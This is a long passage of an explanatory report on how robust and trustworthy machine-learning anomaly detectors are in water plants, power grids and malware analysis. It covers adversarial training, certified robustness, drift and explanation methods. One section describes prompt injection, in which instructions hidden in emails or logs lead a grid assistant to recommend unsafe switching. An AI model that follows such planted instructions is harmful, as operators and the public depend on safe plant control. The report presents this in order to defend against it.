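The most direct way to harden a model is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as a shift of at most 5 millimetres in a level reading. The inner part of the formula finds the change δ in S that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts θ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses, where E denotes the average over the data.

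Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so programmers approximate it. For each batch of training examples, the program alters the examples in several small steps that increase the loss, keeping the changes inside S, and then trains the model on the altered examples. With ten steps, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attack than to classify unaltered inputs.

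The method also reduces accuracy. In the tank example, if S allows a level reading to shift by 5 millimetres, the model has to give the same answer for readings 5 millimetres apart, so it can't react to a real discrepancy of that size, even when no attacker is present. A larger S protects against larger manipulations but makes the detector miss larger real discrepancies.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best model for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, was right 46% of the time under their strongest white-box attack. That was a large advance at the time, but it is too inaccurate for running a plant. A good result against known attacks also doesn't rule out better ones. Upreti and colleagues say that a defence called distillation cuts attackers' success rate to 0.45%, but researchers had defeated it years before that paper, as Erba and colleagues mention.

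Most plant detectors learn only from normal operation, so they have no attack examples to make harder to detect. Erba and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't apply to these detectors. One could still train such a detector on slightly altered normal readings, but this would teach it to tolerate larger deviations, which reduces false alarms and probably makes attacks easier to hide.

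In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training classifiers on labelled attacks. They generated 112,480 adversarial samples from the SWaT attack recording, added them to the recording of normal operation, and report 95% accuracy in detecting attacks. This figure is less impressive because they tested the classifiers on the same attack recording they had used to generate the adversarial samples. Also, 88% of that recording shows normal operation, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate.

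Malikussaid and Sutiyo instead train a detector against a simulated attacker, with each improving in turn. They report significantly better detection of new attacks on SWaT and on a simulated chemical plant. The approach is sensible because it doesn't require real attacks, but it prepares the detector only for intruders who resemble the simulation. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, changes the detector's structure so that it learns only from connections that physically exist in the plant. The project summary claims better resistance to evasion but gives no figures.

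### A guarantee with a radius

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within a stated size can alter a prediction. The method that works for the widest range of models is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact limit. It treats the original classifier as a black box and proceeds as follows:

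1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label each copy, and count the labels as votes.
3. From the count, calculate a cautious lower limit p for the winning label's true share of the vote.
4. If p is not above one half, give no answer. Otherwise give the winning label and its certified radius.

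*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives Cohen and colleagues' settings as 100,000 copies per input and a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. With two possible labels, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. For p = 0.95 this is 1.645, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.41.

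If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, the winning label's share of the vote then cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share therefore stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which gives the formula.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation, and extending it to a larger radius reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12%, and the extra noise reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%. A water-plant detector that certified one decision per second, using 100,000 noisy copies of its input each time, would need 100,000 predictions every second. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if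 the model classified all 100,000 the same way, the radius at σ = 0.25 could not exceed about 0.95.

### What 0.41 means in bar and litres

The certified radius has no physical unit. It is a distance, the square root of the sum of all squared input changes, measured in the scale the engineer chose for the inputs. If the engineer scaled every sensor's operating range to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.41 would mean about 4.1 bar for a pressure sensor with a range of 10 bar, and about 820 litres for a tank with a range of 2,000 litres. If the engineer instead divided the pressure readings by their usual fluctuation of, say, 0.2 bar, the same 0.41 would mean about 0.08 bar. A buyer therefore needs to know the scaling to interpret the radius a vendor quotes.

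The 4.1 bar limit also holds only if the attacker changes a single reading. A detector usually processes a window of readings, and the radius covers their combined change. If an intruder shifts one pressure sensor by a constant amount throughout a 60-second window, the limit per reading drops to 4.1/√60, or about 0.5 bar. If the intruder shifts all 82 sensors of a system like WADI for the whole window, the limit drops to about 0.06 bar. Switching a single valve reading from closed to open, a change from 0 to 1, always exceeds the radius of 0.41.

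Noise with σ = 0.25 adds a random error of typically 2.5 bar or 500 litres to every reading. A detector that has to notice a few missing litres can hardly work with errors that large. The engineer could use a hundredth of the noise, but the radius would shrink in proportion, to about 0.04 bar or 8 litres.

An intruder who controls a sensor can usually report any plausible value, however far it is from the true one, and the operator sees only the altered readings. If the detector labels those readings normal with a certified radius of 0.41, the certificate rules out only that a change smaller than 0.41 has hidden an attack the detector would otherwise have caught. A larger change could still have hidden one. For example, if an intruder freezes a level sensor's reading, the difference between the reported and true levels soon exceeds the radius.

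Ordinary smoothing protects equally in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants that allow different amounts of change in different inputs. BARS, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, applies a related idea to network traffic analysis, where one input may be a packet count and another a duration. It shapes the noise to suit the inputs and the model's decision boundary. This makes the certificates tighter, but someone still has to decide which changes an attacker could actually make.

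### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification, which uses no random noise, treats the network as a set of equations and checks whether any input in a given region produces an unwanted output. Cohen and colleagues divide the methods into exact ones, which always determine whether such an input exists if they finish, and conservative ones, which may fail to certify a network that is safe. Conservative methods often work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits that each layer's values cannot exceed.

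The number of possible cases limits exact methods. In a common type of network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. Fifty units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with each added unit. By 2019, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), but only if the designers had trained the networks in a way that limited what they could learn.

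That was too small for ImageNet photographs, but models of physical plants can be much smaller. Erba and colleagues used a network with 512 hidden units to imitate WADI's normal readings. Size alone need not prevent engineers from verifying a detector on that scale.

Power engineers can describe the region in physical terms. A grid operator can discuss a range of generator outputs in megawatts, unlike a radius of 0.41. Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis used exact verification on neural networks that label a grid's operating state, such as a pattern of generation and demand, as safe or unsafe. Their method finds ranges of inputs over which the label stays the same, and they tested it on model grids with up to 162 nodes. The proof covers only the neural network, so engineers need a separate simulation of the grid to check whether the network has learned to label a dangerous state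 safe.

For plant detectors, such guarantees are still rare. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* describes certification as sparse and reports only one guarantee relevant to its problem. That guarantee limits how far an attacker can distort a series of readings in time, and it does not use any physical laws.

### Do real attackers need such methods?

A white-box attacker can use a model's gradients to calculate how to change each input to mislead the model. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, raises the common objection that research concentrates on such calculations while actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simpler tricks.

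The history of attacks on infrastructure mostly supports them. Malikussaid and Sutiyo report that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into American water systems in 2023 through controllers that were exposed to the internet and often still had default passwords. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the intruders took over the operators' screens and opened the breakers while the staff watched. Neither group had to fool a model. Christopher's survey showed that many operators have no detection designed for OT, so attackers may have nothing to evade.

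Yet attackers have hidden physical damage from operators without calculating an optimised input. Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, replayed normal readings while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The same technique, a replay attack, reduced recall to zero on BATADAL. A plant that tests its detector only against mathematically optimised attacks could miss this simpler kind.

The objection may also weaken as expertise becomes easier to obtain. Thapa and colleagues conclude from their review that advanced AI systems reduce attackers' costs and enable more people to attack infrastructure. They expect these systems to help attackers with reconnaissance, adapting malicious code and coordinating attacks in several stages. If an AI system can do the specialist work of hiding an attack from a detector, the past rarity of such work is a poor guide to how common it will be. However,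 their argument concerns capability and cost, and it doesn't establish that anyone has used these methods against a working plant's detector.

For most operators, changing default passwords and restricting who can write to the control network should come before certified robustness. These measures stop the attacks that have actually happened and reduce the number of readings a more skilled intruder could alter. A plant that has already taken these measures, and that assumes it is safe when its detector raises no alarm, has more reason to test the detector against deliberate evasion.

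### When the input is text

Language-model assistants have the same weakness in a different form. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a log entry or a maintenance document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Such an attack could lead the grid assistant in Thapa and colleagues' example to recommend an unsafe switching action. False information in the document could have the same effect, even without instructions.

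The defences for sensor data carry over poorly to text. A certified radius needs a sensible measure of a small change, which is hard to define for text because adding or deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may preserve its meaning. An attacker who can write a whole document also isn't limited to small changes. An alert-triage tool is especially exposed because it reads records of what intruders did, and intruders can influence their contents.

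Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the assistant can do, an approach they call bounded deployment. The operator gives the system narrow permissions, controls its access to other tools, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires a person to approve important steps. In the grid example, the assistant could not operate a breaker itself. But a person's approval adds little if it is based only on the assistant's own account, so whoever approves the switching action has to check it against the state of the grid.

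## Does a model stay accurate once it leaves the laboratory?

Even without an attacker, a detector can fail because the plant has changed since its training. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. When the difference develops over time, engineers call it concept drift.

Suppose the water plant's old pump lowered the tank level by 0.3 millimetres a second, and the company fits a stronger one that lowers it by 0.4. The detector still predicts the old rate, so it is off by 0.1 millimetres each second the pump runs. If it adds up these errors, the total reaches the 5-millimetre threshold after 50 seconds, and the detector raises a false alarm whenever the pump runs that long.

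A changed treatment recipe is harder to spot. After a wet spring, the plant may dose more chemicals and flush its filters more often. Each reading can stay within its usual range while the combination is new to the detector. Replacing cables with wireless links does not affect the water or the pumps, but it changes the timing of messages, which matters for detectors that monitor the network. Intruders also change their methods, and this kind of drift leads to missed attacks.

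### Resistance to attack does not carry over

Researchers use "robustness" for several different properties. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, distinguishes reliability, which is tolerance of naturally occurring noise, from resilience, which is tolerance of deliberate worst-case changes, and notes that the literature often conflates them. A new pump shifts readings permanently in one direction, so its effect is neither noise, which scatters readings around the right value, nor a deliberate attempt to deceive the model.

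*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested whether models that withstand deliberate changes to known attacks also cope with attacks they have never seen. It used CIC-IDS2017, a widely used recording of five days of network traffic. Zaro trained four detectors and set each one's threshold to raise false alarms on 1% of normal connections. The first test altered known attacks, changing only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing. The larger changes roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. Under the strongest alterations, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks.

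For the second test, Zaro removed a whole family of attacks from the training data, such as port scans or botnet traffic, and measured how much of that family each detector caught. Across six families, the best detector, which combines many decision trees, caught an average of 76.2%, and the worst, a neural network, caught 22.8%. A new family may resemble nothing in the training data, unlike an altered attack, which stays close to the original. Zaro had originally planned to use altered attacks to stand in for new ones. The gap between the two tests reappeared in a second data set, at 16 to 68 percentage points depending on the detector. Both data sets contain ordinary IT traffic, so the gap in a plant could be larger or smaller.

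Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*, why machine learning is poorly suited to intrusion detection. It is good at finding activity similar to its training examples, but security teams most want to find attacks nobody has seen before. Errors also do more harm than they would in recommending books. Normal traffic varies so much from hour to hour that unusual events are common and mostly innocent, so an analyst who gets a correct report of unusual activity still has to work out whether it is an attack. Realistic test data are also scarce because companies won't publish their traffic. Researchers therefore test on the data they can get, which can make a model look far better than it is.

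### Classifiers that trained on next year's malware

Research on Android malware offers the clearest measurement of this effect. Its usual yardstick is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with recall R (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Published Android malware classifiers had reached F1 scores of 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two of them, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The study kept malware at about 10% of the apps because estimates of malware's real share ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

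Researchers had usually shuffled all their apps into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The classifier was therefore trained on some apps from 2016 and tested on some from 2014. Its training data nearly always included relatives of the malware in the test set, but an antivirus company cannot ensure this for next year's malware. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this method with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016.

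| How the data were divided | Malware in training and test | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Shuffled across all years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The classifiers seem to age well in the last row because the unrealistic share of malware completely hides their decay. If 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that calls every app malware has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.95.

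Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules. Every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and harmful apps must come from the same period, since otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones by the Android functions they call. The test must contain a realistic share of malware. The rules changed which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three classifiers but performed worst under realistic conditions. A deep-learning classifier held up best over the two years, although DREBIN beat it in the first few months.

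More recent data show the same decay over a longer period. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four common classifiers on those from 2013 and 2014. The best scored 0.97 on apps held back from those two years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 onwards. On an older collection that ends in 2018, the same classifier declined less, from 0.86 to 0.68. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmful and harmless apps, which breaks the third rule and, if anything, makes the scores too high. However, the test is harsher than normal use, because no company would go a decade without updating its classifier.

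The errors behind these scores matter more to a security team than the scores themselves. The classifier missed 2% of malware at first, then 51% and then 64%, while its false alarm rate on harmless apps fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A team that judged the classifier by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) again found clear decay in *McNdroid*, a newer Android collection, as the gap between training and test grew. Combining several kinds of information about each app worked better than the best single kind, even over long gaps, but did not stop the decay.

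### Flaws in published evaluations

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including testing on the wrong years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common were data that don't represent the real problem, at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and training on information unavailable in practice, in 73%. More than half of the papers reported only laboratory tests. When a pitfall was present, the paper discussed it in only 22% of cases.

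Arp and colleagues reran published systems to see how much such flaws matter. DREBIN caught 96% of malicious apps when the malware came from Chinese app stores and the harmless apps from Google Play. When both came from Google Play, it caught 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because just one app in eleven was malicious.

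Arp and colleagues also tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, on a two-hour recording in which malware infects a small network of cameras and similar devices. They compared it with a simple rule that counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm when the count leaves its usual range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88% of the attack and the packet counter detected 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that almost any method would detect it, so a high score on this recording can't justify using a complex black box. Arp and colleagues don't claim that counting packets would catch this malware on a real network.

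Newer studies still have these problems. *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a later review of security research with large language models, *Chasing Shadows* (2025), found at least one of nine pitfalls in each of 72 papers. According to the review, the papers discussed under 16% of the pitfalls that were probably present.

Traffic from another network is a harder test for a detector than later traffic from the same network, and most studies skip it. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) concludes from earlier work that detectors repeatedly fail on data sets they were not trained on, including data from connected industrial devices. Language models may not solve this. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fine-tuned BERT language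 model beat older methods on familiar traffic but did much worse once the attacks changed. A review, *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), calls the problem unresolved and says that the proposed remedies, including federated learning, lack systematic tests at scale. A buyer should therefore ask for results from a network or plant that supplied no training data.

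### Three obstacles in industrial detection

Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany tried to build one intrusion detector for both the network and the physical process of a plant. Their short paper, *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, describes the obstacles they met.

Their first approach, process mining, builds a map of the steps a plant normally goes through. It needs labels such as "low" and "high", so somebody has to divide continuous readings, such as a tank level, into ranges. The team compared several ways of doing this, and the best one depended on how they measured success. Dividing the readings into ranges that each held the same number of readings gave an accuracy of 77% and a recall of 0.00. The detector was right about three-quarters of the time because it almost never raised an alarm and most moments were normal. A plant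 can't easily find out which method suits it, because the comparison relied on labelled attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) likewise finds from earlier studies that no family of detectors is best everywhere and that rankings change with the measure and the test procedure.

Process mining also requires an expert to configure its many settings, so the team tried a large language model that needs no configuration. Monitoring the whole SWaT water plant took more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they gave the model one part of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, so nobody could have picked out the attacks, except in a part whose readings vary comparatively little. Lenz and colleagues do not name the language model or count the alarms, and a stronger model might do better. Still, the experiment is a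 reason not to expect a general-purpose model to work in a plant without adjustment.

The third obstacle was wireless communication, which can disrupt the regular timing of industrial messages that some detectors rely on. In the team's simulated plant, messages on one wired link arrived every 46.06 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Over a badly disturbed wireless link, the average was almost the same, 45.97 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose to 1.47. If the gaps between messages follow a bell curve, a detector that flags any gap more than three wired standard deviations (1.11 milliseconds) from the wired average would flag about 0.3% of gaps on the wired link and about 45% on the disturbed wireless link.

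Real timing detectors are usually less crude than this, and Lenz and colleagues conclude only that the greater variation can trigger false alarms, which they did not count. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* goes further and presents the problem as a fault of deployed products, which the Aachen team didn't test. The article does suggest a good question for buyers, which is how a product handles a process state it has not encountered before.

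### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model could withhold its prediction when an input is too unlike its training data. The usual method scores how unusual each input is, for example by its distance from the most similar training examples, and passes the case to a person if the score exceeds a limit. This works well in principle for load forecasting. If tomorrow will be hotter than any day in the training data, the program can flag its forecast as an extrapolation, and operators can hold more power in reserve.

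A test for unfamiliar data helps much less with an anomaly detector, whose alarm already means that the data look unfamiliar. The test would react to both a new pump and an intruder. Telling them apart requires information from outside the data, such as a maintenance log that records the pump's replacement.

Classifiers have the opposite problem, because a new attack may look ordinary. Zaro tested a classifier that rejected connections when it gave no known category a high probability, and two anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic. Neither approach eliminated the drop in performance on unseen attack families.

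### Conformal prediction with 99 past errors

Conformal prediction attaches an error rate to a model's output without requiring any knowledge of how the model works. A grid company could apply it to a proprietary load forecast as follows:

1. Pick 99 past hours at random from a period the model did not train on.
2. For each hour, calculate a score, here the difference in megawatts between the forecast and the metered demand, ignoring the sign.
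3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 40 megawatts.
4. For a new hour, report the forecast plus or minus 40 megawatts.

The range will miss the true demand at most 10% of the time. For n scores and a target error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

To prove this, suppose the new hour is like the other 99, meaning that all 100 scores are equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. This holds for bad models as well as good ones, but a bad model's ranges are wider.

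For a malware classifier, the output is a set of labels. The score might be 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the program lists every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A file that the classifier rates 95% harmless gets only the label "harmless", while a file it rates 60% harmless gets both labels, which signals that an analyst should look at it.

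The promise holds only on average over all possible samples of 99 hours, and the true rate for any one sample will usually lie between 84% and 95%. It is also an average over cases, so if 1% of files are harmful, the program could leave the correct label off every one of them and still meet its 10% target. Engineers can calibrate harmful and harmless files separately if they have enough recent examples of harmful ones. Stricter targets also require more data. To hold the water plant's false alarms to 0.1%, the company would need at least 999 scores from normal operation, taken far enough apart that they don't just repeat each other.

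### When the guarantee lapses

The proof fails if the new case is not like the old ones. Zaro's thresholds were set in nearly the same way, at the 99th percentile of the scores for normal traffic. When Zaro shuffled the traffic before dividing it, the false-alarm rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the 1% target. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier traffic and tested three of the detectors on later traffic, the rate was 1.4% to 1.6%, even though all the traffic came from the same five days. A similar increase at the water plant would raise false alarms from 86 a day to between 120 and 138.

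The company can repair the threshold if it learns the right answers quickly. A grid company, for example, can use its hourly meter readings to keep replacing old scores with new ones. Some variants of the method widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target even while demand drifts. Malware thresholds are harder to keep current. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is harmful, so a threshold calibrated on reliable labels reflects apps from about a year earlier.

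The proof does not hold against an attacker, because it assumes that the new score falls at random among the old ones, and an attacker chooses the input and therefore the score. An intruder who knows that the water plant's alarm sounds at 5 millimetres of accumulated error can falsify the level slowly enough to stay at 4.9. A malware author can keep adjusting a file until the classifier lists only "harmless". The 10% error rate applies to ordinary files, so the classifier may be wrong about every file the attacker submits.

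### Retraining where the plant seldom stops

Retraining a model on recent data, the obvious remedy for drift, doesn't always work. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even when retrained.

Retraining in a plant is also slow. Engineers have to record normal operation with the new pump, make sure the recording contains no attack or fault, train the model, set a new threshold and test the result. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation, old equipment and few opportunities for testing among the conditions operators face. Published figures for the cost of retraining under these conditions are scarce.

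Suppose the company installs the pump during its yearly shutdown in April and needs four weeks of recordings to train a new model, which could then be ready in May. But if the detector can stop the pump, the company may not want to install the new model without testing it on the control system, and its next chance to do that is the following April. Until then it has to put up with the false alarms, switch the detector off or adjust the old model. A detector that only reads a copy of the data and alerts a person is much easier to replace, because a bad update can't stop the plant.

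Raising the threshold is a quick adjustment, but it makes the detector slower to catch real faults. If the pump runs for ten minutes at a time, the detector's error reaches 60 millimetres on each run, so only a threshold above that will stop the false alarms. The detector would then take two minutes to catch a frozen level sensor, which it used to catch after ten seconds.

The company can shorten the wait by running the new detector beside the old one without connecting it to any equipment. This will soon show how often the new detector raises false alarms, but not how many attacks it misses. Recordings of earlier attacks won't show that either, because they were made when the plant had the old pump and responded differently.

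## Do explanations show what the model relied on?

When a company runs a new detector beside its old one, sooner or later one will raise an alarm that the other doesn't. Its engineers will want to know which readings led to the alarm. Many explanation methods produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Others find a similar case that would have raised no alarm, or approximate the whole model with simple rules.

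### How the main methods work

Suppose the water plant's detector takes two readings, level and flow, and produces an alarm score between 0 and 1. To see what it does without a reading, an engineer replaces that reading with its usual value. The score is 0.1 with neither actual reading, 0.5 with the level only, 0.3 with the flow only and 0.9 with both. The two readings together raise the score by 0.8, but the level alone raises it by 0.4 and the flow alone by 0.2, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 0.8 between them.

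Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average over the orders in which one could add the readings. If the level comes first, it adds 0.4. If it comes after the flow, it adds 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. Its share is the average, 0.5. The flow adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its share is 0.3, and the two shares sum to 0.8. For n readings, the share of reading i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

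where the sum covers every group S of readings that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score when only the readings in S have their actual values. A plant with 51 sensors and actuators has about 10¹⁵ such groups for each reading. SHAP, the usual software for this, therefore estimates the shares from a sample of groups, although it has an exact shortcut for models made of decision trees.

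LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's score for each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. Suppose the detector computes 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, which reproduces the four scores above. Here a is the level and b is the flow, each scaled from 0 (the usual value) to 1 (the actual reading). Close to the actual readings, LIME would give about 0.6 for the level and 0.4 for the flow. These differ from the Shapley values because LIME measures how the score responds to small changes from the actual readings.

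Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one input changes. The method follows a straight line from a baseline, such as normal operation, to the actual input. It averages each reading's gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the total change in the reading. In the example, the level's gradient climbs from 0.4 to 0.6, so its share is 0.5. The flow's share is 0.3, the same as its Shapley value, though the two methods often differ on more complicated models. A saliency map uses only the gradient at the actual input.

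A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the model would have classed as normal. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, generated them for an autoencoder that monitored a small test rig with a tank, valves and a pump. Their program starts from the abnormal readings x and adjusts a copy x′ in small steps to minimise

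cost(x′) + λ d(x, x′)

The cost falls as the detector's error on x′ falls, d measures how far x′ has moved from x, and λ balances the two. If the program can change any signal, it tends to change all of them a little, so a mechanic can't tell where to look. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore let it change only the signals with large errors. This makes the result easier to read, but relies on the assumption that the signals with the largest errors are the ones that matter.

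A surrogate decision tree imitates the whole model. An engineer runs the model on many inputs and trains a small tree to reproduce its outputs, including the wrong ones. The tree is a series of questions such as "is the level below 500 millimetres?" Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model. A larger tree usually agrees more often but takes longer to read, and eventually becomes too large for anyone to follow.

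### Faithful, convincing or correct

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Engineers can test it by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score should move more than when they change lower-ranked inputs. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Finding the cause, such as the sensor that an intruder falsified or the pump that failed, is a separate task.

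In the water plant, an intruder might freeze the level reading while the detector reacts mainly to the pressure downstream. A faithful explanation would name the pressure sensor, even though the intruder tampered with the level sensor. An operator who has seen many burst pipes may find that explanation convincing. A program that ignored the detector and guessed "level sensor" would identify the cause, but its explanation would not be faithful.

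Published work often fails to distinguish the signals a detector relied on from the signals that were attacked. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a SHAP plot of one confirmed attack as confirmation that its detector located the attack correctly. The attacked level sensors and the neighbouring pumps rank highest in the plot. A single plot that fits the known answer is weak evidence, since readers can't tell how many other plots would have fitted. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), which concerns nuclear reactor signals, is more careful because it recognises that harmless changes in operation and faulty sensors also cause anomalies. After detecting an anomaly, it uses an adapted form of SHAP to judge whether falsified data caused it, then examines correlations between signals to find the falsified sensors.

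An explanation can faithfully show what a model relied on even if the model performs poorly. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of attacks on water-quality monitoring. The classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores across classes, was 0.465, the same as for a program that always gave the same answer. But it ranked unseen attacks above normal readings somewhat more often than chance (0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

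### Eight methods and 156 manipulations

Fung and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether attributions find the manipulated component. They trained five detectors. Two are statistical and treat each signal separately. The autoregressive model (AR) predicts a signal's next value from its recent ones, and PASAD measures how far a signal departs from its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks that predict all the signals together. One is a convolutional network (CNN), and two are recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM). The tests covered the 67 manipulations in SWaT and WADI and 89 from the simulated chemical plant.

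The simplest attribution method ranks components by raw error, the difference between the predicted and the reported value. An earlier study reported that this method located eight of ten SWaT attacks, but SWaT contains 32. To measure accuracy over all the attacks a detector caught, Fung and colleagues divided the manipulated component's place in the ranking by the number of components, then averaged the results. Lower scores are better, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

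| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated component ranked first | Among the first ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

In a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, an average rank of 0.187 means about tenth place. The two statistical detectors caught the most attacks but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because these detectors analyze each signal separately, so components that merely respond to an attack look as abnormal as the one the attacker changed.

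They then adapted eight attribution methods from other fields. Counterfactuals, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security data) need only the model's inputs and outputs. Saliency maps, integrated gradients and two further variants use gradients. The researchers first tested the methods on artificial inputs in which one altered reading was the only source of error. For the CNN on SWaT, the average rank of that reading was 2.6 with saliency maps and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw error. Integrated gradients never outperformed plain saliency maps, perhaps because no single baseline can represent normal operation in a plant that keeps changing state.

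The advantage disappeared on the attacks themselves. At the moment of the alarm, SHAP's average rank was between 0.193 and 0.224 for the three networks, and saliency maps and LEMNA did no better than 0.22. Raw error beat all three methods on every network. The artificial test comes close to measuring faithfulness, because the researchers knew exactly which input had changed the result. The attacks instead test whether a method finds the cause. The detector may have responded to the wrong component, so the poor results on attacks don't prove that SHAP misdescribes it.

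SHAP, LIME and LEMNA explain one output at a time, so Fung and colleagues applied them to the signal with the largest prediction error. That signal may belong to a component that was only reacting to a problem elsewhere in the system.

### Why timing and valves spoil the result

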